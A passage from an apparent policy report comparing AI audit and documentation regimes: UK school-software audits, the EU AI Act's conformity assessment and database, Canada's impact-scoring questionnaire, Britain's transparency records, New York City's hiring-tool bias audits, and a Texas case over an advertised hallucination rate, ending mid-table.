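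Voluntary audits may have to be confidential, since fewer companies would volunteer if they expected bad publicity. But the ICO can also order audits, so it does not depend entirely on volunteers. It could at least name the suppliers that had fixed their faults. As things stand, the audits may improve 28 companies' practices without helping schools choose between them.

A smaller programme looked more closely at how products behave. The EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, examined ten widely used platforms between September and December 2025. Its auditors read documents, inspected the technology, walked through each system and compared the suppliers' claims with what they saw. The institute told Parliament's Education Committee in written evidence that suppliers typically relied on policies, rather than working controls, to show compliance. Some could not produce a completed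 data protection impact assessment or evidence of security tests, and rules for AI features were often weak or absent.

This evidence supports the ICO's findings but is hard to weigh, because the institute does not say how many of the ten platforms failed on each point, how it chose them or which they were. Its full report had not yet been published. The institute also recommends that independent auditors verify school software, which is work it does itself. Neither the institute nor the ICO reports how often a chatbot's filter let harmful content through or a safeguarding alert failed to arrive, though the requirements on filtering and alerts are the easiest to test.

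### A certificate for school software

The government had earlier declined to put standards for classroom technology into law and would only "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. On 10 November 2026 it opened a consultation on a broader certification scheme. The Department for Education would run the scheme and certify products that meet safety requirements, and it may make participation compulsory if too few suppliers join (Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*). The plans cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs and schools' record systems (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

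Certification would spare thousands of schools from repeating the same checks, and a public list of certified products would give them the names that the ICO withholds. The value of certification would depend on whether the department's assessors run the products or only read the suppliers' documents. The assessors would also need a rule for retesting a product when its supplier changes the underlying model, and pass marks that the current standards lack, such as the share of harmful requests a filter must block.

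## Documents that governments require

Governments already require documents for some AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires a detailed file for each "high-risk" system, Canada's federal departments fill in a scored questionnaire, and British departments publish a short record for each tool. The British government is still consulting on what suppliers of school software must prove to get a certificate.

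### What an AI provider must produce in the EU

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It may serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or biometric identification. Or it may be a product, or the safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as some medical devices and toys do. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

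Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must keep a risk management file, which records the harms it foresees and what it has done about them. It must also test the software against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Amsterdam had no such threshold when it ended its welfare pilot. Requiring one could turn a vague assurance into a claim that can be audited. However, the company chooses the threshold itself, and the Act requires only that it be appropriate to the system's purpose.

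The technical documentation describes the system's design, data and tests, and must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form for this documentation.

The company may use the Act's exception for processing sensitive data to detect bias only if other data would not be enough and it records why. The amendment extends the exception to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require those newly covered to check for bias.

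The software must also be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, a copy of the law, gives three purposes for the logs: spotting risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping deployers monitor the system in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for only six months or more. If an applicant complains a year after her rejection, the logs of how the software handled her application may therefore be gone, even though its full documentation still exists.

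Finally, the company writes instructions for employers that cover what the software is for, how accurate it is and how staff should oversee it. It also registers the software in an EU database.

A customer that adapts an AI system can become its provider. If an employer adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the provider's duties pass to the employer, and the original developer must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer could be responsible for documentation that it cannot write without the developer's help.

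### Who assesses conformity

A conformity assessment is the procedure for demonstrating that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The company that made the hiring software carries out its own assessment, which makes this a first-party audit with legal force. The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes this procedure, called "internal control", for every use listed in Annex III except biometrics. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

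Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies, the assessment organisations that EU governments designate, also evaluate systems for employment and education before deployment. This contradicts Article 43, which sets a procedure for those uses that does not involve a notified body.

The Act's preamble explains why most providers may assess themselves. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the risks these systems pose, so lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. To judge how well self-assessment works, the Commission will need somebody to re-examine a sample of the systems assessed this way.

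Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the official technical standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, a notified body examines their quality management and technical documentation. It can also demand the training data and carry out its own tests. EU law calls this a third-party assessment, although the provider chooses and contracts with the notified body. Several scholars cited by Jacobs and colleagues criticise this arrangement. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

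AI in regulated products follows the procedure in each product's own law. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply standards that cover every requirement, and the amendment confirms that adding AI does not remove this option. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the whole approach neglects risks specific to AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises conformity assessors, so they have a professional stake. But they are right that an AI component counts as high-risk only if product law already requires outside assessment of the product, usually because of its conventional hazards. Vehicles were already outside the procedure, and the amendment also excluded machinery, for which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into separate rules.

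### New dates and missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The amendment, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities

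Older systems in private hands may never have to comply. The Act covers a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and further copies of the same model are also exempt. A company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling that version to new customers without producing any of the required documentation. Software companies update their products often, so the reach of the exemption will depend heavily on which updates count as significant.

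The European Union gave late technical standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without these standards, much of the Act is hard to audit. For example, Article 12 requires logs that provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". One engineer might log only each applicant's final rank while another logs every input and software version, and both could claim to have complied. Accountants would probably find this rule too vague to use as a criterion.

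The missing standards also affect who assesses a system. Until harmonised standards or substitute specifications exist for biometric systems, their providers cannot assess themselves through internal control and must go to a notified body. The hiring company may assess itself with or without standards, so it has the least outside help in interpreting the law and the least scrutiny of its interpretation.

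National supervisors have tried to fill the gap. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published a non-binding *Conformity assessment guideline* "pending the approval" of the standards. The amendment requires the Commission to make sure that supporting measures are ready in time. It also removes the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans for monitoring systems after sale. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom but will make it harder for supervisors to compare plans.

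### What the public will be able to see

| Document | Who writes it | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management file and technical documentation | Provider | Authorities; a notified body, if the procedure involves one |
| Logs | The system, automatically | Provider and deployer; authorities on request |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployers and the public |
| Declaration of conformity | Provider | The public |
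| Database entry | Provider; public bodies for their own use | The public |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some other deployers | The public, in summary, if a public body wrote it |

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what goes into the database. For the hiring software, the public will find its purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the instructions and the declaration of conformity. The test results and the risk management file stay with the company, so outsiders won't be able to see the evidence behind the declaration.

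The database also has gaps. It covers only the uses in Annex III, so it omits AI in regulated products, and Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* shows that critical infrastructure is exempt too. According to the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, an early version of the site, only supervisors can see the entries for some security-relevant systems. These may well include reoffending scores like the one the Dutch probation service used. Private employers do not register the systems they use, so a rejected applicant cannot look up which software an employer has and depends on the employer's separate duty to tell her.

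A provider that decides its listed system is not high-risk must still register it. After the amendment, which cut two items from this entry, the public can see which exemption the provider relies on but not its reasoning. The provider must document that reasoning, and national authorities can ask for it. They will have reason to ask, because there is an incentive to choose a low rating, as the Netherlands Court of Audit described.

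Some public bodies can obtain more of the documentation. An authority that enforces equality law can request it from the market surveillance authority, which supervises the EU's AI Act nationally and must get the documentation from the provider if necessary. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. When it finds a breach, it must publish the decision and name the company. The British data protection regulator did not do this after auditing school software.

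### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government uses documentation to decide which safeguards a system needs. Departments must complete the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for systems that make or support administrative decisions. They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final version.

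The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The percentage that determines the impact level is:

score = risk points / 169, multiplied by 0.85 if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points

A department needs at least 62 points to get the reduction, because the threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6. A score of up to 25% puts the system in Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% in Level II (moderate), 51–75% in Level III (high) and above 75% in Level IV (very high).

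Suppose a department plans a system that recommends which benefit applications to refuse. These invented answers give it 90 points:

| Risk area | Examples of what the questions cover | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups | 13 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it | 10 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its outputs | 11 | 15 |
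| Decision | The kind of decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, income, how reversible the decision is | 30 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security | 24 | 55 |
| Total | | 90 | 169 |

Dividing 90 by 169 gives 53%, so the system starts in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points by consulting widely, planning an appeal route and taking other precautions, the score drops to 45% and the system moves to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay in Level III. The level determines what peer review is required and how much humans must be involved in decisions.

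A fixed reduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early. It also makes the 62nd point far more valuable than any other, so a department just short of it may look for the easiest box to tick. The precautions can reduce how much human involvement the rules require, even though they do not reduce the harm to someone the system wrongly refuses.

A more serious weakness is that the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. Suppose the team in the example cannot answer data questions that would have added six points. Its total falls to 84, or just under 50%, and the system is rated Level II without any mitigation. A department that knows little about its data can therefore end up with lighter safeguards than one that has investigated and found problems. Giving unknown answers the highest score would reverse that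 incentive.

The points reflect officials' judgement. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board's staff decide how much each question counts, and have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports another revision in June 2025, with more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The same percentage may therefore mean different things in assessments from different years. But outsiders can inspect the scoring rules and challenge them.

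### British records for each tool

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), British public bodies are asked to publish how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. The completed template describes the tool but does not score it or determine which safeguards it needs.

The standard has existed since early 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, according to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Most other public bodies are only encouraged to use it. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows public bodies to withhold information that could endanger safety, hinder law enforcement,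 harm someone's commercial interests or help people game the system. These reasons are sensible, but agencies can invoke them most easily for the tools most likely to hurt people, such as fraud scores.

Making algorithmic transparency records mandatory greatly increased their publication. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. More than two years of largely voluntary publication before that had produced about six.

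### How many records exist, and how good they are

| | EU | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write the document | Providers of high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Federal departments with automated decision systems | Mainly central government departments |
| What follows from it | The provider may sell the system | The safeguards for the system's impact level | Publication only |
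| Records published | Main duties start in December 2027 | 22 by August 2024 | 136 by August 2026 |

The Canadian figure comes from the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, and is out of date because the Government of Canada has since published more assessments, including one in August 2025 for facial recognition in passport applications. The British figure comes from Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a private site that collected records from 73 public bodies. That figure fits the official trend, since an entry on the OECD's website, *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, put the number at 125 some months earlier.

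These totals do not show which government is more open, because Canada's questionnaire covers only systems that help to make administrative decisions, whereas a British record may describe a chatbot that answers questions from the public. Both totals are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tools should have a record. The British government aimed to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within scope that its departments had identified by March of that year, and the OECD entry reports that it succeeded. That target left out the departments' associated public bodies, tools that came into use later and any that the departments had overlooked. The Dutch Court of Audit found gaps in its country's register through a separate survey. A similar survey in Britain would test how complete the records are, which matters because a minister pointed to them when an MP asked whether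 the government had a register of its AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)).

There is even less evidence on the records' quality. *Working in the open*, by Britain's Government Digital Service, reports that the unit assessed in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. It says the work provided insights for future transparency policy, but not how well the records did. Trust is also a poor measure of quality, because Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register would probably reassure a reader even though it is outdated. Checking a record's accuracy requires comparing it with the tool in use.

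Canada asks departments to have documents ready to support their answers. It also asks them to update published assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change, which should prevent entries like Amsterdam's from lingering for years if departments comply. But departments set the schedule themselves and typically have to produce the evidence only if somebody requests it.

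### Does the paperwork become the point?

The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, described auditing in 1996 as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation under audit creates new procedures and documents for the auditor to examine, and may come to treat producing them as the task. Staff then spend time describing a model when they could be testing it, and a complete file reassures people even if the model doesn't work.

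Several of the earlier cases support this worry. The impact assessments for Smart Check did not predict how it would behave in use, and when the EDDS Institute audited school software, suppliers typically showed its auditors policies rather than working controls. Documentation also costs money. EU lawmakers concluded that the AI Act had created a heavier burden than expected, and the cost is hardest on small firms, which have fewer people to write the documentation.

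An investigator needs something to compare the system with. Dutch inspectors could find the swapped formulas in the probation service's risk score because the developers had published the correct ones. At DUO, by contrast, investigators had no document explaining the weights. Verma and colleagues describe the same problem in AI development generally, where auditors can't validate data because developers keep poor records of how they collected and labelled it. The AI Office can make a company preserve its documents, but this doesn't help if the company never wrote the ones investigators need.

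The probation case supports both sides, because publishing the model protected nobody until inspectors checked it against the code. A provider that assesses itself under the AI Act could easily repeat the service's mistake if it reads its file carefully but never recalculates a result. The objection therefore supports checking documents against running systems much more strongly than it supports writing fewer documents.

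The objection has some force against documents that commit their author to nothing. An investigator can use a specification, a version history, a threshold fixed before testing or a log of results to prove the organisation wrong. A paragraph about the importance of fairness takes just as long to write but gives the investigator nothing to check. The Commission has not yet shown which kind it will cut when it designs the simplified form for smaller companies. If the form keeps the thresholds and test results and drops most of the prose, small providers will save work and supervisors will lose very little.

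## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use certain hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year, and employers must publish a summary of the figures. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The EU, by contrast, will let makers of hiring software assess it themselves and keep the test results private.

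### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to score or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. A tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways this can happen under the city's rules:

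- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a manager's opinion.

These conditions depend on how the employer uses the software. A company that weights a tool's score and a manager's rating equally may meet none of the three, while a competitor that gives the score slightly more weight needs an audit of the same product.

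The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that the job must be tied to an office in the city for the law to apply. Software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people are not yet candidates.

The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors. Since the employer or the vendor hires the auditor, this is a second-party audit, although the law calls the auditor independent.

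The published summary must give the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also explain where the data came from and how many people belonged to an unknown category. Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, but a general notice on their careers page is enough. DLA Piper describes a right to opt out. Wright and colleagues read the law more narrowly and say an employer must offer another procedure only if some other law requires one, for example because of a disability.

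The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reported penalties of $375 to $1,500 per violation, which can accrue daily. The text of the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so employers can't easily work out what a breach would cost.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. An employer could meet every requirement of the law with a tool that rejected all women. The law does not require companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", although some news outlets reported this when it took effect, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims.

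### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances to the next stage. Auditors use it to calculate the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Gerchick and colleagues give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

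US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would drop to 0.78 if one fewer woman advanced. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, and it ignores the number of applicants. If a tool treated men and women identically, the numbers advancing from groups of 100 men and 100 women would still differ by at least ten about one time in six. With 1,000 of each, a ratio of 0.8 would almost never occur by chance.

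When a tool scores candidates without selecting any, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the published audit would not include.

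### Applicants who do not state their sex

Many applicants leave the questions about sex and race blank, and the auditor has to leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If *x* applicants are unknown, the lowest possible selection rate for women assumes that all of them were women whom the tool rejected, and the highest assumes that all were women whom it advanced:

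women advanced / (women + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (women advanced + *x*) / (women + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the men's rate of 0.5 gives the range for the impact ratio in the example:

| Applicants of unknown sex | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

With 20 unknown applicants, the tool may treat men and women equally or fall well below the four-fifths line. The verdict is therefore "undecidable", as it was for the lender with 200 missing applications.

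In 83% of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

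They recommend that auditors publish such ranges and also report how many of the unknown applicants the tool advanced. The second figure may help in some cases, but it would hardly narrow the range in this example. Even if the auditor knew that the tool had advanced nine of the 20, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00, depending on which of the 20 were women. DUO's auditors filled the gap in their data with figures from the national statistics office. New York's auditors have no such source, and DCWP forbids them to use software to infer a person's sex or race.

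### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no public list of audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and had found 44 reports by early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and usually one type of job. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but they published their data and code so that others can check the results.

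They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. But much of that software may only store applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how many broke the law.

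Three quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers, including data on different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide a bad result. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants and advance 50 of the men. Nine of them also advance 50 women, but the tenth advances only 25. The pooled ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.95, and all ten can publish it, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5.

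Readers usually could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted a report on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the four reports seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The law may well permit this, but the four reports would then provide less evidence than a reader would expect.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there is too little historical data. DCWP required only an explanation of the test data's source. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit will tend to find similar rates for every group because it doesn't test the tool. The researchers could not identify the type of data used in the remaining 9%.

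Other details were often missing or wrong:

- 86% of the audits had no identifiable date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires.
- 62% did not identify the type of job, which the law does not require.
- 54% contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the highest-scoring one.
- Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13.

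Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two without a saved copy.

The results look better or worse depending on whether one counts audits or ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always in a comparison that involved race. Wright and colleagues had earlier collected 386 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. These findings can both be right, because an audit that reports 20 ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, has a 56% chance of containing at least one that is, if the ratios are independent. Some low ratios also come from groups so small that the outcomes of one or two people determine the result. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native Hawaiians and American Indians.

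One auditor reported that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor had to supply its own.

### Null compliance

In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement of the law began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

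It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the researchers argue that nobody outside these companies can know. They call this "null compliance": an outsider finds no sign of compliance but cannot establish non-compliance either. An employer without a published audit may

- not use such a tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool is outside the law;
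- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it to reduce legal risk;
- have posted the audit where nobody finds it.

Some of these employers are acting lawfully and others are not, but their websites look the same to an applicant. A missing notice is even less informative, because the employer may have sent it by post or email. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

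The Dutch Court of Audit had the same problem with the national Algorithm Register, but it could ask government organisations directly what AI they used. The students had no such power over private employers. Null compliance also makes it impossible to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, since the published audits may come mainly from employers with good results.

### Why an employer may prefer silence

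Suppose an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants. By publishing it, the employer complies with Local Law 144 but also gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence that they would otherwise have to obtain through a complaint or a lawsuit. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish such results, and applicants have already sued the software company Workday over its screening tools.

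Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for an employer that publishes nothing at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. An employer that thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that much faces an expected cost of about $5,500. A discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum penalty.

The safest choice for such an employer may be not to measure the ratio at all. The employer could also give the tool's score a little less weight in its decisions and conclude that the law no longer applies. DLA Piper advises companies that already have an audit to consider a "privileged review" by outside lawyers, which they can usually keep confidential in court. This is ordinary legal advice, but it means some of the most careful checks may never become public.

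In many markets, people are suspicious of a seller who stays silent, because they assume that one with good news would share it. Null compliance weakens this pressure to disclose. A company that withholds a bad result looks the same as one that reads every application by hand, so job seekers have little reason to avoid it. Wright and colleagues infer these motives from the incentives and have no direct evidence of how many employers acted on them. Much of the silence may also be due to employers not knowing about a new city law.

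### The state audits the city's enforcement

In testimony on a bill about AI in the civil service, DCWP said it had not received a significant number of complaints under Local Law 144 and described its approach as "education-first". State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

His auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, and tried to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these test calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and conducted the ones with the repeated HireVue results, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces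 the law.

Given the test calls, the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. Even people who knew enough to complain usually failed to get through, and most applicants don't know whether a tool scored them.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had listed as publishing audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several.

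The range of impact ratios above 1 suggests that parts of the rule are vague, so two competent reviewers could disagree. But the city's reviewers had also not followed their own procedures. They had not used DCWP's "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office. The review also covered only companies that had published something. To find others, the state's auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might sell or use such tools. DCWP did not do this.

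DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviews and, where useful, demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process to look for violations on its own initiative, and it did not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

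DCWP's refusal to look for violations is the most serious of these problems. Applicants who never learn about a tool cannot complain about it, so better handling of complaints would not expose the employer using it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

### Enforcement under a new commissioner

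DCWP gave that response before January 2026, when the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put Samuel Levine in charge of the agency. Levine had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency's first initiatives under him concerned hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

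AI became a higher priority later in the year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. By mid-November the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division for data-driven investigations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The law firm also noted that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. A subpoena could establish whether an employer that discloses nothing uses a covered tool, which the students could not determine. It is unclear how far the agency has applied its new resources to Local Law 144.

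### The case for the law

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as "first-in-the-nation" and an example of cities acting where there is no comprehensive national legislation. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also call it promising and a landmark. It created a market for auditors, gave them a place to try out methods, and made public some information about hiring tools that companies would otherwise have kept private.

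Getting these figures published is an achievement. Gerchick and colleagues could identify random test data, repeated results and missing applicants only because the law made employers publish their numbers and explain where the data came from. The EU's AI Act requires much more documentation, but a job seeker in New York may learn more about how a tool treats women than a job seeker in the EU would.

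There is also a case for not setting a pass mark. Four-fifths is a crude threshold, and a fixed threshold gives vendors and auditors a reason to choose data that meets it. Disclosure lets readers apply their own standard, and discrimination law still covers the worst results. This argument works only if the figures describe the employer's own applicants and enough employers publish them, and so far neither is true.

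Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. Researchers would no longer have to search for audits, and employers could not overwrite earlier results. This would not end null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would have nothing to register. The EU makes providers register the exemption they rely on. New York could similarly require every employer that scores applicants with software to publish either an audit or its reason for being exempt. An employer could still give a false reason, but DCWP would have a specific statement to check.

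## Vendors' accuracy claims and management certificates

New York makes employers publish bias figures for hiring software, but most buyers of AI have to rely on what the vendor tells them. Texas challenged an error rate that an AI company had advertised to hospitals. Workday, which sells hiring software, has a certificate for how it governs AI, while thousands of job applicants are suing it for discrimination.

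### The error rate Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals sent Pieces patient data in real time, according to the Office of the Texas Attorney General. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Pieces as telling hospitals that it drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

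Software that summarizes patient records sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces false statements that sound plausible, such as listing a drug the patient never took. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the vendor Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate.

The number means little unless a buyer knows which errors count as "severe", who decides, whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or something smaller, and whether the vendor counts errors before or after doctors correct the draft. A hallucination rate also may not count omissions, although a summary that fails to mention an allergy can be as dangerous as one that invents a drug.

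### How the definition changes the rate

Suppose clinicians compare 10,000 summaries with the patients' records. Each summary has 20 sentences and 300 words. They find 600 false statements, never more than one in a summary. Of these, 24 could seriously harm a patient, and the doctors who used the summaries overlooked three of the 24. These invented figures produce nine different error rates:

| What counts as an error | Number | Per summary | Per sentence | Per word |
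|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 600 | 6% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| A false statement that could cause serious harm | 24 | 0.24% | 0.012% | 0.0008% |
| A harmful statement that the doctor also overlooked | 3 | 0.03% | 0.0015% | 0.0001% |

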